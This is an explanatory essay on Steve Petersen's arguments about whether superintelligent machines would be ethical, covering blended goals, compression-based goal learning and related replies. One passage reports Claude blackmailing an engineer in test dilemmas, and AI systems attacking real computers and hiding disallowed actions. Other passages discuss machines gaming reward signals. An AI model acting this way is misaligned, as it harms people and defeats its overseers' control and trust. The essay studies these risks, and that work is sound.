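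A machine that can copy and modify itself has no sharp line between its future self and its descendants. Bostrom suggests that we might distinguish such agents by "teleological threads", the goals that continue through them, rather than by their bodies or memories. Petersen extends these threads back to the machine's predecessors. A machine designs its successors to pursue its own goals, so it must recognize that its predecessors, including its human designers, designed it to pursue theirs. If they built it to make paperclips, it can guess why they wanted them and try to make useful ones. If its designer was a mad scientist, she too had predecessors, and no sharp line separates her goals from other people's. The machine ends up seeking coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

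The backward step is Petersen's own addition, and it is the hardest to accept. An agent has a reason to care about its successors' goals because they will affect whether it gets what it wants. Its predecessors' goals have no such effect and matter only as evidence about what a vague goal was supposed to mean, so their influence should fade as the goal becomes precise. Even while the goal is vague, a machine could take its designers' intentions into account without giving any weight to strangers' wishes.

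Petersen knows that coherence alone does not make an agent good. He cites Allan Gibbard's reply to the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, that a Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering could be thoroughly coherent. Petersen hopes coherence will be enough to make a machine good when it also has the right beliefs about how blurred the lines between agents are. But it is hard to see why those beliefs would stop Caligula. He could accept all of them and still use what he knows about other people's goals to make them suffer.

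The argument also has an exception for goals that leave nothing to learn. Designers might, for example, specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size, and tell a machine to make as many as possible. Petersen is inclined to think that a superintelligence could not have a goal this simple, because having many means to an end may make the end more complex, but he admits that if he is wrong "we would still be in serious trouble".

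Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%, because several plausible claims all have to be true. By 2020 he was calling his paper the best comfort he could come up with in response to Bostrom, though "pretty cold" comfort. In a 2023 newspaper article, *Time for a timeout on 'horrors' of A(lien) I(ntelligence)*, he described his academic response to Bostrom as a stage of denial and said that Bostrom had already considered and refuted his objections.

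Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends the independence of intelligence and goals without discussing the 2017 argument. He grants that a superintelligence might be better than any human at working out what is right. But if it wants only paperclips, it has no reason to change that goal, because doing so would probably lead to fewer paperclips. Similarly, Dung says, someone who wants their football team to win should not want to lose that desire, since they might then join the other side. He also considers the view that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without feeling motivated to do it. He replies that even if this is true, it shows only that a machine that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone was not judging sincerely.

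Dung's main argument applies to an agent whose goal is already settled, while Petersen writes about an agent whose goal is still unsettled, so the two positions are compatible. Which matters more depends on how people build the machine. Dung notes that developers can train current systems to maximise almost any reward, however pointless, and that some game-playing programs have learned to go in circles collecting points. If a superintelligence came from similar training and its reward fixed its goal, it would fall under Petersen's exception. Dung leaves open whether just any reward could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

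### Blending simple goals

In *Machines learning values*, Petersen takes the danger for granted and asks how designers could give a machine a vague goal with friendly content. This is difficult because a system's behaviour often fits several goals. A frog that snaps at a small dark moving thing might be after flies, food, or just dark moving spots. If it snapped only when the thing was also warm and smelled right, fewer of these explanations would fit. Petersen thinks the same is true of a machine's goals. A machine that gets its reward only from pictures of paperclips may want only pictures. If its reward also depends on the feel of wire going in and the sound of clips landing on the pile, it more plausibly wants paperclips.

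He therefore proposes a "miktotelic" agent, from the Greek for "blended goal", whose complex final goal blends many simple ones. He illustrates this with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored the options on ten objectives. Petersen imagines three of these objectives and invents scores for them.

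| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Plain sum | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard gets 35 + 24 + 8 = 67 and Columbia gets 25 + 18 + 18 = 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Harvard gets 21 + 24 + 16 = 61 and Columbia gets 15 + 18 + 36 = 69. Petersen argues that people agonise over such weights because they think some combinations would be better for them than others. He takes this as a sign that they are trying to specify a further, vaguer value, such as happiness. Someone who thinks hard choices have no right answer could reply that people agonise because the stakes are high.

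Petersen also says that the simple goals in a blend must not be freely exchangeable, because otherwise they would amount to a single goal. The example does not meet this condition, since a weighted average lets the goals be exchanged at a fixed rate. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, three extra points of culture always make up for losing four points of comfort. Petersen's more complicated rules avoid this. One of them adds a penalty that grows exponentially if a signal's total over a period falls too low, so that other signals cannot easily make up for it.

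To get a machine to make people happy, Petersen suggests rewarding it for many signs, including smiles, laughter, contented sighs, reports of happiness, certain brain scans and the absence of coercion. A machine rewarded only for smiles might fill space with microscopic smiling faces, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned. With many signs to balance, it may have to start theorising and conclude that one thing lies behind most of them, a step that resembles finding a pattern in data. Petersen stresses that this is only a possibility. The machine would still have no reason to care about the thing behind the signs if it could produce all of them itself, and he had conceded in 2017 that multiple signals are less likely to help with a machine that can redesign its own reward system.

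He calls the most obvious difficulty the "recipe problem". Nobody knows which simple goals, in what mixture, would produce a friendly complex one. Designers can't rely on trial and error, as cooks do, because a first error with a superintelligence would probably leave no chance to try again. Raiffa's scores show how sensitive the result can be to small changes in the weights. With weights of 4, 3 and 3, Columbia wins by 65 to 64, but with weights of 4.2, 3 and 2.8, Harvard wins by 64.6 to 64.2. Designers would also have to decide which complex goal to aim for. Petersen suggests giving the machine simple aversions and inclinations that match our judgements of particular cases, and letting it look for the principles that best unify them. An aversion to violence might then give way when wider principles justified a particular violent act.

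Recent experiments show that whether trained values carry over to new situations depends greatly on the training material, though they do not test this proposal, because none of them gave a model a set of simple goals to blend. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied Anthropic's language model Claude in fictional dilemmas that tempted it to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer. Training one version on about 10,000 examples of resisting very similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of them to about 1%. Examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice worked equally well with a twenty-eighth as much text, and led to better results on a broader test of behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found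 that two models given identical training on examples could adopt different values, depending on which statement of intended behaviour they had studied beforehand. Outside such tests, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, as Jack Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He says that one reason to study what happens inside a model is to anticipate how training will shape its alignment.

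## What compression adds to reasoning about goals

Petersen's two papers on machine goals draw on compression in only a few passages, mostly footnotes. Their main text uses Thagard's model of coherence, in which a reasoner looks for the arrangement with the highest total score. Both papers also quote a survey of specificationism by Elijah Millgram. In a footnote that appears in both papers, Petersen writes that he now leans "toward an alternative Millgram also mentions" and cites Grünwald's 2007 book on minimum description length, the method that adds the length of a hypothesis to the length of the data encoded with its help. Petersen doesn't explain in either paper how this alternative would work for goals.

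In Thagard's model, someone has to supply the scores, such as how badly two guests get on or how strongly a belief conflicts with a goal. Minimum description length measures every conflict in bits, so the scores follow from the choice of code. But the method is for choosing hypotheses about data, and a final goal does not seem to be a hypothesis.

In another footnote to the 2020 paper, Petersen calls a reward signal simple if its Kolmogorov complexity is low. He says the blended goal is complex in a different sense, because even a superintelligence could not work out in a reasonable time how best to satisfy it. The wedding example illustrates the difference, since it takes fewer than 300 bits to specify any one of the possible seating plans, but no computer could find the best one by checking them all.

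By the measure Petersen uses for patterns, a blend of simple goals is itself fairly simple, a consequence he does not discuss. If ten reward signals take 200 bits each and the rules for combining them take 500, a program of about 2,500 bits specifies the entire blend. This measure, Kolmogorov complexity, ignores running time, so it does not measure the difficulty that is supposed to make the blended goal mysterious enough to need learning. Logical depth, roughly the time the shortest programs take to run, would come closer to measuring that difficulty. James Ladyman and Don Ross use logical depth in their definition of a real pattern.

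The word "coherence" also appears in *Composition as pattern*, where Petersen uses Kolmogorov complexity to explain the "internal organizational coherence" that a cat has and a cat-plus-table lacks. This coherence is among the parts of an object, not among beliefs and desires. Niagara University lists AI risk and the theory of patterns as separate issues in his research.

In the 2017 paper, Petersen also says that leading designs for general AI "simply take goal specification for granted". One of his examples is AIXI, an idealised agent designed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI predicts its future inputs by Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The reward is a number that arrives with each input, so compression affects AIXI's predictions but not its goal.

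In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth and Hutter allow a wider range of goals by using a utility function that scores whole histories of actions and inputs. Some of the programs that AIXI uses for prediction stop producing output, so they predict only the beginning of a history. Wyeth and Hutter compare treating the missing part as the agent's death with treating it as ignorance about what comes next. Either way, the designer still has to supply the utility function.

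### Several explanations of the same data

Petersen's account of explanation could connect his theory of objects to a theory of goals. *Multiple Patterns, Multiple Explanations* (Petersen 2023) divides a compression of data x into a program p and an input n, so that the reference machine outputs x when it runs p on n. Roughly, p contains the regularity in x and n contains the noise. The program is a pattern in x if p and n together are shorter than x. As in minimum description length, a longer p improves the compression only if it shortens n by more than the length it adds.

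A pattern can compress a string without explaining it. For example, a long string with more 1s than 0s is compressible, but that regularity doesn't explain why 1s are more common. Petersen therefore starts from the best compressions, the pairs with the shortest total length. He takes the pair with the shortest program and calls that program, p*, the "proper explanation" of x. Another pattern p partially explains x if knowing p shortens the description of p*, that is, if K(p*|p) < K(p*).

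Petersen uses McAllister's example of a temperature record from one place. The record contains a daily cycle, a yearly cycle, slower cycles from sunspots and the Earth's precession, and a trend from climate change. A programmer who wanted to compress the record as much as possible would write a routine for the daily cycle and add the other patterns on top. Each pattern is therefore likely to be part of the proper explanation, and none competes with the others.

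Petersen measures how far two partial explanations p and q compete with the formula

[I(p:p*) + I(q:p*) − I(pq:p*)] / min[I(p:p*), I(q:p*)]

where I(p:p*) is the number of bits that p saves in describing p*, and pq is the two programs joined together. Suppose the daily cycle saves 300 bits, the yearly cycle 200, and both together 500. The result is 0, which means that they complement each other perfectly. Now suppose that a third pattern includes both the yearly cycle and the warming trend and saves 260 bits. Adding the plain yearly cycle to it saves nothing more, so the result is (200 + 260 − 260)/200 = 1, and there is no reason to use both.

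Scientists rarely if ever have a proper explanation, and no general method can compute one. In practice, Petersen would ask whether each of two patterns helps compress the other's noise. For example, the daily temperature pattern leaves each day's average as noise, but the yearly pattern predicts these averages, so the two probably belong together.

Petersen's definition of a proper explanation is sensitive to differences of a few bits. The program p could be a short general-purpose interpreter, with the regularity moved into n. This makes the total slightly longer, and the definition excludes it only because it requires the total to be exactly the shortest possible. If the definition allowed a few bits of slack, as the field usually does, the same interpreter could be the proper explanation of everything.

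Petersen wrote the chapter in reply to a 2007 paper by McAllister, who has since taken a stronger position. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister argues that if any pattern in data is real, all of them are. Any dataset is the sum of any pattern of the same length and a suitable remainder. Since the world causes the whole dataset, he reasons, something in the world must cause each component. For example, astrophysicists once disregarded the lines that ozone leaves in starlight as noise, but another researcher later used them to study how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century.

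The example shows that noise can contain useful information, but the general argument is weaker. A reading of 7 can be written as 100 plus −93, but nothing in the world need have caused the 100. Petersen can also reject most of McAllister's patterns because they do not compress the data. An arbitrary pattern leaves a remainder about as irregular as the original data, so describing the pattern and the remainder takes more bits than describing the data alone. McAllister does not discuss this reply and cites the 2023 chapter only for the point that patterns vary in form, complexity and noise. However, his argument that changes in noise can make a spurious pattern the best compression still applies to Petersen's proper explanations.

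In *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, Andersen (2024) answers critics who invent perverse examples of patterns by arguing that the bare definition of a pattern is not meant to rule particular examples in or out. This reply may satisfy a pragmatist about what exists, but a machine that has to act on a pattern still needs a way to choose one.

A machine must also choose which details of the world to ignore. Petersen points out in the 2020 paper that even a superintelligence could not keep track of every arrangement of particles that would make the same chair. The machine's goals seem to determine which details are relevant, but if they do, the machine might learn to describe the world in a way that makes its goals look satisfied. Compression offers a standard of abstraction that does not depend on goals, which might remove this risk. But the details that matter most can take up very few bits. In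 a photograph of a hospital ward, a few pixels might distinguish a sleeping patient from a dead one, and a description that tolerates a little noise could lose them.

Petersen has since published a chapter, "Abstractions by patterns", in *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), which he edited with Tyler Millhouse and Don Ross. The book grew out of a 2022 workshop the editors organised with Dennett. One open question listed on the workshop's web page, the Santa Fe Institute's *Real Patterns in Science and Cognition*, is how to tell models that capture a high-level pattern from models that capture a low-level one. Dennett had planned to respond to each chapter but died before he could, as Millhouse recalls in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026).

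### Scoring a goal in bits

Petersen does not work out how description length would judge a goal. The following illustration, with invented figures, is one way to do it on his behalf. Suppose people look at 1,000 objects and say whether each is the kind of paperclip they want. Listing their verdicts takes 1,000 bits. A machine looks for a rule that predicts the verdicts and then lists the exceptions, at 10 bits each, which is enough to pick out one object among 1,000. With 10,000 objects, each exception takes 14 bits. If the rules are wrong equally often in both cases, the totals are:

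| Rule | Length of rule | Total for 1,000 verdicts | Total for 10,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent wire | 50 bits | 1,050 bits (100 exceptions) | 14,050 bits (1,000 exceptions) |
| Bent wire that holds paper without snapping | 300 bits | 500 bits (20 exceptions) | 3,100 bits (200 exceptions) |
| The same, with many further clauses | 900 bits | 900 bits (no exceptions) | 900 bits (no exceptions) |

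With 1,000 verdicts, the 300-bit rule gives the shortest total description. The 50-bit rule doesn't compress the data, because its total is longer than a plain list of the verdicts. Moving from the 50-bit rule to the 300-bit rule adds 250 bits to the rule but removes 800 bits of exceptions, whereas moving on to the 900-bit rule adds 600 bits and removes only 200. With 10,000 verdicts, the 900-bit rule gives the shortest total, so enough evidence can justify a complicated goal.

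This resembles reflective equilibrium, the method Petersen recommends for finding ethical principles. One generalises from judgements about particular cases, then revises the principle or rejects a judgement, depending on which is more coherent overall. Description length would give that choice a definite answer, because each exception and each extra clause adds a specific amount to the total length.

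The number of bits needed to record the exceptions depends on the code. Instead of listing 100 exceptions one at a time, a machine could number all the possible sets of 100 objects and give the number of the right set, which takes about 464 bits instead of 1,000. With another 10 bits to say how many exceptions there are, the totals for the three rules become roughly 524, 448 and 910. The 300-bit rule still has the lowest total, but the crudest rule now has a lower total than the most exact one.

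The method also takes the verdicts as given, and has no rule for whose verdicts to collect or what to do when people disagree. A machine seeking short descriptions could ask only easy questions, or persuade people to say yes to everything, since a program of a few dozen bits can print a thousand yeses. Petersen might answer that no agent seeks coherence purely for its own sake, because it must also satisfy the desires it already has, but a coherence reasoner could revise those desires too.

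The method also does not distinguish important verdicts from trivial ones. The 20 exceptions to the 300-bit rule might all be refusals of clips made by melting down hospital equipment. The rule would then be right about 98% of the objects but miss the cases that matter most for safety. Petersen argues that a goal precise and simple enough for people to program will not match our values, yet description length favours such a goal when there is little evidence. Designers could give important exceptions more weight, but they would then be supplying the weights themselves, as in Thagard's model.

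McAllister's point about noise is a problem here too. Suppose the rule "shiny wire" also takes 50 bits and has 100 exceptions, mostly good clips that happen to be dull. If a factory starts polishing its good clips, the exceptions might fall to 20 and the total to 250 bits, half the total for the rule about holding paper. People would want paperclips for the same reasons as before, but the machine would now choose the wrong goal.

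### One cause behind many signals

Petersen's work on patterns comes closest to his work on goals when the miktotelic agent has to work out what single phenomenon lies behind its many reward signals. A theory of patterns should explain when such a phenomenon exists, but Petersen sets that question aside in a footnote.

Suppose a machine checks for ten signs of happiness at 1,000 different moments, and each sign is present about half the time. If the signs are unrelated, recording them all takes 10,000 bits. But if they all depend on one hidden state and each departs from it 5% of the time, the machine can record the state in 1,000 bits and the departures in about 286 bits per sign, or roughly 3,900 bits in total. Petersen's theory suggests that the signs then form a pattern, because describing them jointly takes so many fewer bits.

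The calculation shows that the signs vary together, but it doesn't identify the hidden state, which could be happiness or just being among friends. If the machine learned to produce all ten signs at once, the departures would disappear and the total would fall to about 1,000 bits. A single cause would then explain the signs even better, but that cause would be the machine's interference.

### Goals and mistakes

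Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove a more general limit in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They imagine an observer who knows how a person would behave in every situation and wants to infer the person's goals. The observer must divide the behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and may do so badly. Many divisions fit the same behaviour. The person could be perfectly rational and want to do what they do, or perfectly irrational and want the opposite. The person could also want nothing and have a planner that produces the behaviour anyway.

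A description of the behaviour plus a short fixed instruction is enough to specify any of these absurd divisions. No division that fits the behaviour can be much simpler, because it must also describe that behaviour. So simplicity gives at most a slight reason to prefer a sensible division to an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the sensible one to be more complex, since it contains extra information about which actions are mistakes. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess might be playing badly or losing on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs further assumptions about people's values or errors, which can't be learned from behaviour alone.

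The paperclip example has the same problem. The 300-bit rule and its 20 exceptions together take 500 bits. The exceptions could be mistakes by people whose goal is the 300-bit rule, or they could be part of a 500-bit goal that people apply without error. The total is the same either way, so description length does not show that the 20 exceptions were mistakes.

In 2017, Petersen similarly suggested that a superintelligence may just be trying to learn a complex function from actions to utilities, and that the way this complexity divides between its values and its estimates of the world may be "largely arbitrary". He was writing about a machine's goals and beliefs, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann write about goals and planning. He offered the idea as a source of hope, because it might mean that no superintelligence could have a dangerously simple goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's result weakens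 that hope, because complex planning could make a machine's behaviour very complex even if its goal is only to make paperclips.

One response is to require more than simplicity. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI project looks for a decision algorithm that compresses the causal workings of a person's brain, according to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. The algorithm must also have coherent probabilities, be instrumentally rational, and explain as much as possible. The rationality requirement rules out the perfectly irrational planner, and the explanation requirement counts against the planner that wants nothing. These requirements are the kind of extra assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs. The brain's workings also provide evidence that is missing from behaviour.

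### Research on alignment since 2021

Petersen has since moved into technical research on AI alignment. According to his curriculum vitae, Survival and Flourishing funded an extra semester of sabbatical for this work in 2021–2022. He then received teaching-reduction grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (2022–2023), Nonlinear and the Center for AI Safety (2023–2024), Survival and Flourishing (autumn 2024), and Open Philanthropy (2025–2027).

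In 2022 Petersen gave a talk called "Learning your One True Utility function" at a workshop on metaethics and AI in Eindhoven. Two talks in spring 2024 had titles that link his two subjects, "Abstraction for AI alignment" and "From AI alignment to information theory". That autumn he spoke on abstraction by patterns and on learning one's "one true utility" at ILIAD, a Berkeley conference on theoretical alignment research. His more recent talks, on agency, include "Optimization processes and agents who give a damn", given with Rosa Cao in autumn 2025, and "Agents that give a damn", given at Carnegie Mellon University in spring 2026.
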